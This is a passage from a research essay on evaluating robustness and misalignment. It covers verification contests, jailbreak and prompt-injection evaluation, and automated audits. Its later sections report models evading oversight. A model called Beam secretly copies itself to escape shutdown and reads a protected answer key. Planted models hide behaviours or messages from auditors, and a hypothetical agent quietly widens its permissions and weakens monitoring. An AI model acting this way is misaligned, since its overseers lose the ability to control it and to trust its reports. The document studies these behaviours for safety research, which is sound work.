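The improvement is large at radius 1. At radius 36/255, which allows one color value to change by 36 steps, the biggest network beats BRONet by only half a percentage point, though it does so without the extra images. Certified accuracy rises slowly with network size. In a trial on 400 of the ImageNet labels, increasing the network from about 64 million parameters to 1 billion raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

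Randomized smoothing still certifies far more images at this radius, about 60% of ImageNet with its best versions. But a Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error and needs one run of the network instead of thousands.

### The verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest between verifiers. Every problem uses ONNX files for the network and VNN-LIB files for the region and the condition. The organizers run all the tools themselves, on hardware of equal cost and with a time limit for each problem.

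A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for "unknown", and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. It should therefore answer only if it has a better than 94% chance of being right. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark, or set of related problems, gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems, so the maximum score was 2,400. The table shows the top five of the thirteen tools, plus SuperSimple, which came ninth. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack, then tries linear relaxation without splitting.

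| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

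Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The 94% figure makes verification look easier than it is, because almost a third of the problems involve text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and the top two tools solved all of those problems. The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some other benchmarks.

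| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binary networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
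| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 network is by far the largest, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain operations that don't reduce to an on-or-off choice as a ReLU does. The benchmark makes the task easier by using only two or three layers, replacing one standard operation with a simpler one, and setting the bound at ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual bound on CIFAR-10. But it also excludes the easiest problems, so 123 out of 200 understates how often verification succeeds on these networks.

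The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and received full marks, but this result needs confirmation. The proposers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose a faulty verifier. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Verification works best on networks trained to be easy to verify. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained such networks on CIFAR-10 and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. At the standard bound of 8/255, it certified 35.49% of the pictures for one network and ran out of time on another 1.34%. That network's robust accuracy therefore lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, a much narrower gap than attacks and certificates usually leave. The certified 35.49% is also a far better l-infinity guarantee than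 smoothing gives. But the network's clean accuracy is 57.19%, well below the RobustBench leader's accuracy under attack.

### Exact counterexamples and unchecked proofs

In 2026 the organizers began requiring counterexamples to lie exactly inside the stated region. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance because computers round numbers, but this enlarged the region. For example, the two-input classifier's label at the point (2, 1) is provably constant for l-infinity changes of up to 0.2857, but a change of 0.2858 can flip it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could prove robustness at 0.2857, another could submit a counterexample, and both would count as correct.

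The organizers still allow an error of 0.0001 in the network's output, because different software can compute slightly different values for the same input. A tool receives points for a counterexample that depends on this allowance, but the organizers don't use that counterexample to penalize a tool that claimed a proof.

The contest has no equivalent check for proofs. A claimed proof is only as reliable as the verifier's code, and a false one is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks address this by hiding counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss, or by converting 3-SAT puzzles with known answers into networks. NeuralSAT received eight of its 94 penalties on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require verifiers to output proofs that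 other software can check.

### Regions without a data point

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype has 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five possible instructions, and the lowest score wins. One of the ten properties they checked covers an intruder straight ahead and approaching:

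- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The direction is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead.
- The relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so the aircraft are almost nose to nose.
- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960.

For every input in this region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This property requires no labelled example or measure of similarity. The condition comes from what a safe system should do, and it could be stated because all five inputs are physical quantities with known units. Any formal specification of an AI system's conduct would likewise need a region and a condition that a computer can evaluate.

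Reluplex proved several of the properties and found a counterexample to one, an input where a network's output differed from the table of instructions it was meant to reproduce. Katz and colleagues treated robustness around individual points as a separate kind of property. They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network on neighboring inputs, but succeeded only with small networks.

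Verifying the original ten properties has since become much faster. The first runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu benchmark, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The cersyve benchmark covers the whole range of states that a controlled system can be in. Each problem combines a controller, a model of the system's motion, and a network that marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every state marked safe obeys the safety constraints and that the controller never takes the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. Three tools solved all 12 problems, which involve systems with two to six state variables.

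Such proofs cover only what the files describe. In the quadrotor benchmark, a small neural network approximates the physics of flight, so a proof of stability applies to that approximation and not directly to a real quadrotor.

The gap is wider for text. The small text classifiers in the competition come from safeNLP, a benchmark based on questions such as whether a chatbot is human. Its developers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the lists as the region. The classifier had to give every point in the box the same label. The top tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the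 language model that produces the numbers.

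## What each tool needs from the set, and the test case of jailbreaks

Image researchers were using norm balls before they had a leaderboard, standard ways to refute claims, or certificates for large networks. That order of events suggests an argument about misalignment evaluation:

1. Leaderboards, refutations and proofs all depend on a set of inputs fixed before testing.
2. Misalignment evaluation has no agreed set of inputs.
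3. No available substitute does the same work.

If all three premises are true, researchers can't rebuild the tools for misalignment. The evidence from image research is most relevant to the claim that the tools depend on a fixed set. The ε-ball has several useful features that this claim doesn't distinguish, and the tools don't all rely on the same ones. The collision-avoidance proofs, for instance, covered a region that had no labelled example at its center and wasn't defined by a norm.

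### Six features of the ball

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the perturbation set has these features:

- A program can check membership. It subtracts the original picture and looks for the largest difference.
- The right answer is known throughout the set. Every altered picture inherits the original label, which is usually still correct.
- A program can check failure, because it only has to compare two labels.
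- One number orders the sets by size. Everything allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.
- The shape permits search and bounds. An attack can return to the ball after each step, and a verifier can follow the ball's edges through the network.
- Everyone uses the same set.

A set can have some of these features without the others. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is a large change under any of the usual norms. Researchers can include such changes by defining the set with human judgment instead of a norm. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on human subjects, discusses a definition that includes an altered picture if a person would give it the original label and wouldn't suspect that anyone had altered it. The correct label is then known by definition, so a program can still detect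 a wrong one. But only people can decide which pictures belong to the set, so an automatic search has no boundary to stay within and a verifier has no region to analyze.

### What each tool uses

| Feature | Leaderboard | Refutation | Smoothing certificate | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check membership | needed | needed if the claim is bounded | needed | needed |
| The right answer is known throughout | needed | needed only for the counterexamples | needed only to show correctness | a condition on outputs is enough |
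| A program can check failure | needed | helpful | needed | needed |
| One number orders the sets | helpful | helpful | needed | not needed |
| The shape permits search and bounds | needed | helpful | needed | needed |
| Everyone uses the same set | needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |

A leaderboard needs the most from the set. RobustBench's organizers must be able to reject attacks that leave the ball. They score thousands of altered pictures per model, which would be impractical if people had to label each one. They also need one attack that works on every entry without tuning, and the one they use, AutoAttack, depends on the ball's simple shape. All models must be tested on the same set, because scores on different sets couldn't form a ranking. The size ordering is only a convenience, because a leaderboard can run at a single bound.

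Refutation requires much less of the set. A critic has to show that the defender's claim covers certain inputs and that the model gets them wrong. Someone must be able to measure those inputs if the claim has a bound, as Fort did when he caught an attack exceeding 8/255, but not if it covers every possible input. People can judge the counterexamples by hand, however the critic found them, and nobody else has to use the defender's set. Ordering perturbations by size helps with sanity checks, such as confirming that accuracy doesn't rise as ε grows.

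Randomized smoothing needs a program that sorts outputs into labels, because each certificate is based on the labels for up to 100,000 noisy copies of an input. It also needs noise whose distribution shifts in a known way when the input changes, and a distance measure for stating the radius. The proof doesn't use the correct label, which is why a certified digit classifier could be wrong about redrawn digits.

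Verification needs an input region and an output condition that a computer can evaluate, expressed so that the verifier can propagate bounds through the network. The region can be a box defined by ranges of distances and speeds, with no ε. A shared set makes verifiers easier to compare, but a proof is just as valid without one.

So the first premise holds for leaderboards and, with some changes, for proofs, but it is mostly false for refutation. If the table is right, researchers who drop the bound on inputs should still be able to refute claims, but they should struggle to rank defenses or prove anything about them.

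### A contest with no bound on the pictures

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed an image-classification contest with no perturbation ball. A defender's model labels each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. An attacker may submit any picture, and a single confident error breaks the defense. The first defense to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money. The model must also label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly, so it can't always abstain.

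There was no original picture to supply the label, so a panel of people had to agree unanimously that each submission showed a bird or a bicycle. Because human judging takes time, the plan limited each team to ten attacks a day. It also let defenders appeal. The contest would classify each defense only as "broken" or "not yet broken", with no equivalent of robust accuracy.

The project published a scoreboard only for a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two of them confined to norm balls. In December 2019 one entry scored 100% on all three. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, still describes the full contest as in preparation. Only the part with fixed inputs ran, which is weak evidence that the missing bound stalled the full contest, since contests also stall for many other reasons, including money and staff time.

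### What became harder with language models

Attacks on language models are a larger test of the same prediction. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material a model will read, such as an email or web page, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Researchers usually place no limit on the text of either attack.

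*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones. Jailbreaks and prompt injections both have six of the seven difficulties it lists, all except the difficulty of saying where one piece of training data ends and another begins.

They say the bound is missing because the ball exists to keep the original label correct, and a jailbreak has no such label. Instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever the prompt was, so a jailbreaker has no reason to stay near any original prompt. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, add that people don't usually inspect a model's inputs, so an attacker gains little by hiding the changes.

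Yet some prompts shouldn't count as jailbreaks. If a prompt contains a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, getting the model to comply reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues find no general standard for excluding such cases.

Search is harder because text is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), and gradients are a poor guide to changing them. Rando's team and Schwinn's team both cite evidence from 2024 that people found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. This left defenders without an equivalent of AutoAttack, though automated methods may have caught up as models have improved.

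Jailbreak evaluation usually relies on another language model, called a judge, to decide whether a response is harmful. Judges make mistakes, and attackers can fool them. If a defense filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing every harmful response that the judge misses. Prompt injection is easier to evaluate, because a program can often check whether the model carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email. However, the set of possible inputs is still unbounded.

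Schwinn and colleagues also note that a sanity check for attacks on image models doesn't work for language models. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, but even unlimited attacks on language models often failed without a lot of manual work. So when an automated attack fails, a tester can't easily tell whether the model is robust or the search was poor.

The gray-square argument works because no classifier can give one square ten different labels. It fails for jailbreaks because a language model can refuse every request. That would make the model useless but never harmful, so no amount of freedom guarantees the attacker a success. Checks on the attacker's effort still work. For instance, an attacker who keeps every success can't do worse with a thousand attempts than with the first hundred of them.

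### Refutation without a bound

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, choosing and adapting an attack for each one. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The team checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't merely fooled the scoring method.

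None of this required an agreed perturbation set. Each defense's developers had reported a figure on a benchmark they picked, which gave critics a claim specific enough to refute. But Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defense's original evaluation, so the results come from different tasks. They warn that the numbers aren't necessarily comparable across defenses, so a developer can't use the study to choose among the twelve.

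Schwinn and colleagues had doubted that language model defenses would be refuted in large numbers, as image defenses had been. They expected the computing power needed for attacks to deter outside researchers. The refutations came within the year, although the team that produced them included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have far more computing power than most critics.

Checking a refutation has become harder too. Anyone with a published image classifier can rerun a counterexample years later. Many language models are available only through a company's servers, and Rando and colleagues note that companies update these models without notice. A prompt that worked in March may fail in April, and an outsider can't tell whether the company fixed the weakness or only blocked that prompt.

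### Why the scores don't compare

Most jailbreak papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the attack gets a model to fulfil. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two such rates can be compared only if both estimate quantities worth comparing and the measurements are valid. They find published comparisons that fail each condition.

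In one study, a new method had a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model and an older method had 31%. The new method sampled 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. The older method produced one response. Repetition alone can create a gap of this kind. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

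$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$$

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, with a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but many of the other methods had scored below 60%.

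The requests themselves can be poor test items. Those 160 prompts came from the earlier study, and each was meant to violate a company's usage policy. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. Similarly, Schwinn and colleagues note that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it.

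Errors by the judge add a further distortion. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models both give harmful responses half the time. On the first, the judge flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

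Real judges can do much worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under attack. An automatic judge had flagged all of the responses as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on average. The sample exaggerates the problem because it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. But an attack success rate counts flagged responses, and an attack that produces thousands of responses gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake.

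Refutation can work even with a bad judge, because a critic can read the responses and throw out the false successes. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly exempt testing that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism, because it produces examples of bad behavior without trying to measure how common they are. A ranking requires numbers that everyone produces in the same way. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single safety protocol used consistently across leading models. Developers use different threat models, judges and limits on the number of attempts.

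### Putting a bound back

If the missing bound is part of the problem, restoring one should bring back some of the tools. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tried this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* by limiting how unnatural a prompt may be. They counted how often each token directly follows any given token in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. They then slid an eight-token window along the prompt and computed each window's perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability of its seven neighboring pairs. If each pair had a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity would be 1,000. No window may exceed 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets.

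A program can check this limit with a lookup table, and lowering it always gives a smaller set, so it shares two of the ball's features. It also allows attacks to be compared again. Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to the limit and measured how much computing each used. The strongest attack's average success rate across ten models fell only from 89% to 82%. It beat attacks designed to produce natural-sounding text, although many people had dismissed it as impractical because its prompts looked like gibberish. The scores still depend on a judge, though, and the limit doesn't guarantee anything about the prompts that satisfy it.

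*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) sets a numerical limit on the response instead of the prompt. It searches for harmful responses above a likelihood threshold ε, so a smaller ε enlarges the set by allowing less likely responses. On a Llama 3.1 model, the search found jailbreaks in 12.5% of cases at ε = 1, 24.2% at 10⁻⁴ and 31.3% at 10⁻⁸. A working search should find more jailbreaks as the set grows, so having ε restores one of the lost sanity checks.

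Jain and colleagues suggested limiting the attacker's compute instead, measured in model runs. That makes attacks easier to compare, but it limits the search rather than the inputs. Once somebody has found a successful prompt, anyone can reuse it with a single run.

Certificates are possible again if the bound is on the number of edited tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adapts smoothing to text by hiding tokens instead of adding noise. It classifies many random selections of a prompt's tokens as safe or harmful and uses the majority label. An edit can change a vote only if the selection includes an edited token. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and each selection keeps five. One edit can affect 25% of the votes, so a label that starts with more than 75% is guaranteed to win. Two edits can affect 44.7%, so the label needs more than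 94.7%. Three can affect 60%, so even a unanimous vote could be overturned.

The inequality printed in the paper is weaker, requiring only that the winner's lead exceed 1 − 2P, where P is the chance that a selection avoids every edit. With two edits in the example, P is 0.553 and the requirement is negative, so any winner would get a certificate even though the edits could change nearly half the votes. This appears to be a mistake, and certificates based on it would need recalculating. Even a correct certificate for two edits covers very little, because a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt. Two edits can also turn a harmful request into a harmless one, in which case the label should change.

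The earlier defense SmoothLLM makes random changes to a prompt's characters and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It proposes a certificate that allows a small chance of success, using rates measured on two kinds of attack. Because those rates come from known attacks, the guarantee doesn't extend to an attacker who searches for a prompt that still works after more changes, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every change within the radius, whoever designs it.

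### Is a set needed at all?

Some researchers think language models make the problem simpler. Whether "cat" is the right output from an image classifier depends on the image, but a language model should not give instructions for building explosives, whatever the input. On this view, failure depends only on the output, so defining it doesn't require a set of inputs.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested a simple case in which a response is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". They trained three models to avoid the word. With the better of two training methods, all three avoided it on every ordinary test question. Under attack, the trained models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on attacked prompts raised the figure to about 100%, but new attacks cut it to between 0% and 8.7%. The inputs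 had no bound, but a program could check every failure, and the defenses were refuted as clearly as any for images.

One defense, a filter that blocks any response containing the word, did hold. It works for every possible prompt, so it amounts to a certificate over an unlimited set of inputs, and the proof takes one line. The view that only outputs matter is therefore right in an important case, when a program can recognize every bad output. Nobody then needs a perturbation set to define or prevent failure.

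Harmful output is much harder to recognize than a particular word. Kim and colleagues found serious flaws in the definitions real benchmarks use, and Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions, so that no single answer is harmful. With misalignment, the same action can also be right or wrong depending on the situation. A coding assistant that rewrites a test may be cheating, or it may be doing what the user asked. An output filter can't distinguish the two without the user's instructions, so evaluators still have to decide which situations to examine and what the model should do in each.

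Another defense of the current approach is that the field was right to leave toy problems behind. Rando and colleagues concede that researchers could have limited jailbreaks to short prefixes or a few edits per sentence, and that most chose to study real attackers instead. Schwinn and colleagues, arguing against their own position, note that people have found simple rewordings that defeat most leading models, which automated attacks had missed. A benchmark restricted to small edits might have missed them too. Companies also filter their models' inputs and outputs, so testing a model without those filters may not show what an attacker faces.

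This is a good reason to study unbounded attacks. Mądry's digit classifier, for example, resisted perturbations inside its ball but not changes to the background. Boreiko and colleagues think that agreement on the ball sped up research on image robustness but held back work on other threat models. Still, a ranking or a proof needs the ball's features. Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement against the strongest attacks and doubt that current evaluations can track progress reliably.

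## How misalignment is evaluated without an agreed set of inputs

The argument from image research also depends on the assumption that misalignment evaluation has no agreed set of inputs. Jailbreak researchers do not limit which prompts count, but they agree that the input is a prompt and the failure is a harmful response. When the concern is a model's aims, neither the input nor the failure is clear. A failure-inducing input is a whole situation in which the model does what the evaluation should rule out. The situation includes instructions, documents, tools, the model's own earlier steps and any sign that somebody is watching.

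Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express this as a formula. With M for the model's weights, T for the prompts, memory, tools and interface around it, and C for its users, tasks and oversight, the behavior of the deployed system is

$$B=f(M,T,C)$$

Their example is a pair of medical assistants that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two assistants behave differently, so a test of the model alone can't predict the behavior of both.

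Vishwarupe and colleagues found that a model's surroundings don't have a fixed effect that a tester could add to its score. In their trial with 180 transcripts from three leading models, a prompt telling the model to help users check its answers raised one model's rating for such help to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. That trait is very different from a hidden aim, so the evidence is indirect, but there's no obvious reason why hidden aims would be easier to predict.

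An alignment claim in the same form as a robustness claim would be that B is acceptable for every pair (T, C) in some set X. Work on verification showed that X needn't be a ball, but it must be a set that someone can write down, and three kinds of case make that hard.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a model falsifies records only when it believes that nobody will check them. A tester can put "nobody reads these logs" in the instructions, but the model may not believe it. Another model may notice that the company has no customers and conclude that the whole situation is invented. The tester needs situations that the model takes to be unobserved, and no program can decide whether a given situation belongs to that set. Membership depends on the model, so a test that the model recognizes is outside the set, whereas a tester can check membership in an image perturbation set by subtracting one image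 from the other before running the model.

Researchers have deliberately built models with such conditions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to hide messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it classifies its task as generating synthetic training data. An auditor who never gives it such a task, or gives it an unconvincing one, won't see this behavior.

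Role-play raises a different problem. Suppose a user asks for a thriller and the model, speaking as a rogue AI, describes how it will copy itself to another computer. The aim belongs to the character, so if evaluators include such requests, any model that can write fiction fails, much as any classifier fails when the attacker may replace the picture with a different one. But evaluators can't exclude every instruction to misbehave. In 2026, models that testers had told to play the attacker in a security exercise broke into the systems of real companies.

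An instruction can also change what an action reveals about the model. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a language model on programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. The models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, for example by framing a human colleague. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but scored about the same in those scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat. A judge who sees only the cheating can't tell the models trained with that prompt from those trained without it.

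The last case is a long task in which each step is harmless on its own. Suppose a company asks a model to cut the cost of its computer systems. On Monday the model shortens how long the company keeps its logs. On Tuesday it sends security alerts to a mailbox that few people read, and on Wednesday it widens its own account's permissions so that a nightly job can run. An administrator might approve each change, yet by Thursday the model has broad access that nobody monitors. A judge therefore has to read all the steps and decide whether together they amount to a failure.

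Over a long task, a model's own outputs become part of its later inputs, so nobody can list those inputs before the run. With three reasonable options at each of 60 steps, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible runs. An image classifier answers only once, on an input the attacker picks. The image's perturbation set is far larger than the number of runs, but the attacker can use a gradient to search it, and the same label is correct everywhere in the set.

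### Automated audits

In practice, evaluators write scenarios and have other models act them out. A common tool for this is Petri, open-source software that Anthropic researchers released in October 2025. The company Reflection used a version of it on Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters that anyone can download. As the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, the audit ran like this:

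1. A researcher writes a scenario. It gives the tested model a job to do with tools, plus an opportunity to weaken some control over itself. The job never requires the model to touch that control.
2. An auditor model simulates every tool and service that the tested model uses, for up to 60 turns. It can return to an earlier turn and try another continuation.
3. A judge model reads the whole transcript and grades it from 1, for no violation, to 10, for a complete one. Reflection used the same model as auditor and judge.
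4. The researchers discard an audit if the judge finds that the tested model recognized the test, that the setup was invalid, that the model never reached the decision, or that the transcript lacks evidence of what happened.
5. The elicitation rate is the share of the remaining audits with a grade of 7 or higher.

The job must not call for interfering with the control. This excludes the villain case, because nobody asks the model to misbehave. Reflection wrote 16 scenarios and ran each 20 times, for 320 audits per model.

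| Behavior | Scenarios | Audits before discards | Beam's elicitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | 3 | 60 | 0% |
| Continuing to run without permission | 3 | 60 | 30% |
| Tampering with a test of itself | 4 | 80 | 10% |
| Weakening oversight | 6 | 120 | 0% |

The 30% comes entirely from one scenario, in which Beam learns that it will shut down for good before it can finish a job. Beam started copying itself to an outside workspace so that a copy could finish the work, and it never disclosed this. It usually acknowledged beforehand in its reasoning that the rules forbade the export. If discards were spread evenly, Beam did this in about 90% of that scenario's runs and committed no clear violation in the other two scenarios, so the 30% average doesn't match its rate in any of the three. If Reflection had written nine more scenarios in which Beam behaved well, the same model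 would have scored 7.5%.

Robust accuracy and Beam's rates are both averages. Everyone on the robustness leaderboard averages over the same test images and searches for the worst case around each one, while Beam's rates depend on which situations Reflection's researchers happened to think of.

The tampering behind the 10% figure is milder. Beam read a protected answer key after it had already worked out the answers, and didn't change what it submitted. Reflection rated the risk of losing control of Beam as "Limited", partly because both violations seemed to serve the task rather than Beam's own survival. That interpretation relies heavily on the reasons Beam gave, and a model that knowingly breaks a rule to finish its work is a problem regardless of what it says about survival.

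Reflection's team lists several limits. The audits measure how often a model takes an opportunity in an invented scenario, which doesn't establish that it could defeat real controls or that it would try to in real use. Low rates can also mislead. Several other models scored zero on the copying scenario only because they didn't notice the shutdown would interrupt their work, so a more attentive model can score worse without having worse aims. Even for the same scenarios, 60 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of a few percent.

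Other teams run Petri on different inputs. Jose and Stastny ran 101 of its 173 standard starting instructions and scored transcripts on the 8 of its 38 scales that were relevant to misalignment and on which their models scored differently. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 starting instructions and kept the 50 transcripts that looked most concerning or bizarre. Each choice suited its study, but scores from one study can't be compared with scores from another. Petri gives evaluators a common procedure, as AutoAttack did for images, but not a common set of inputs.

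### Planted behaviors

When an audit finds nothing, the model may have no flaws or the audit may have missed them. Nobody knows which is true for an ordinary model, so researchers have started to plant flaws in models through training and see whether an auditor can find them.

AuditBench has 56 such models, most with flaws subtler than sabotage. One favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and one writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B, a public model, in four ways. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behavior, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that describe a fictional model called PRISM-4 showing the behavior in evaluations. They then trained every model not to confess,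 either by giving it examples of evasive answers to imitate or by also penalizing confessions.

The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions the target at length and then submits ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeds if another model decides that any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the results:

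| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied first words forced into the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal values meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

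In the three best setups, another model wrote the varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the auditor seldom used them well. The honesty technique made the audits worse because the altered models often claimed misalignment they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

The Petri summaries helped the auditor find the model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But with the summaries, it found the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs instead of 60. Auditors who read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted flaws involve.

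The auditor's success depended at least as much on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model as on which tool it used. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the flaw from documents and only imitated evasive answers, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and were penalized for confessing. On the models trained on conversations, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Much of the best tool's overall lead came from the models trained on documents, possibly because the tool asks models to continue documents.

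AuditBench is a leaderboard for auditors, with models in place of test images and planted behaviors in place of labels. It shares much of what made RobustBench work, including a fixed public set and known answers, but a good score does not directly measure the aims of a new model. How much a clean audit lowers the chance that a new model is flawed depends on the auditor's miss rate. Suppose one new model in ten has a hidden flaw, and an auditor finds 58% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 4.5%. If the auditor finds only 22.2% of flaws, the chance falls to 8.0%. Both figures are optimistic because the AuditBench auditor always submits ten guesses, and with a real model someone would have to check each one.

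The known answers are also a weakness, because an auditor that had memorized the 14 published behaviors could submit any ten of them and succeed 71% of the time, well above the best tool's rate, without asking the target anything. Future versions will need behaviors that auditors haven't seen.

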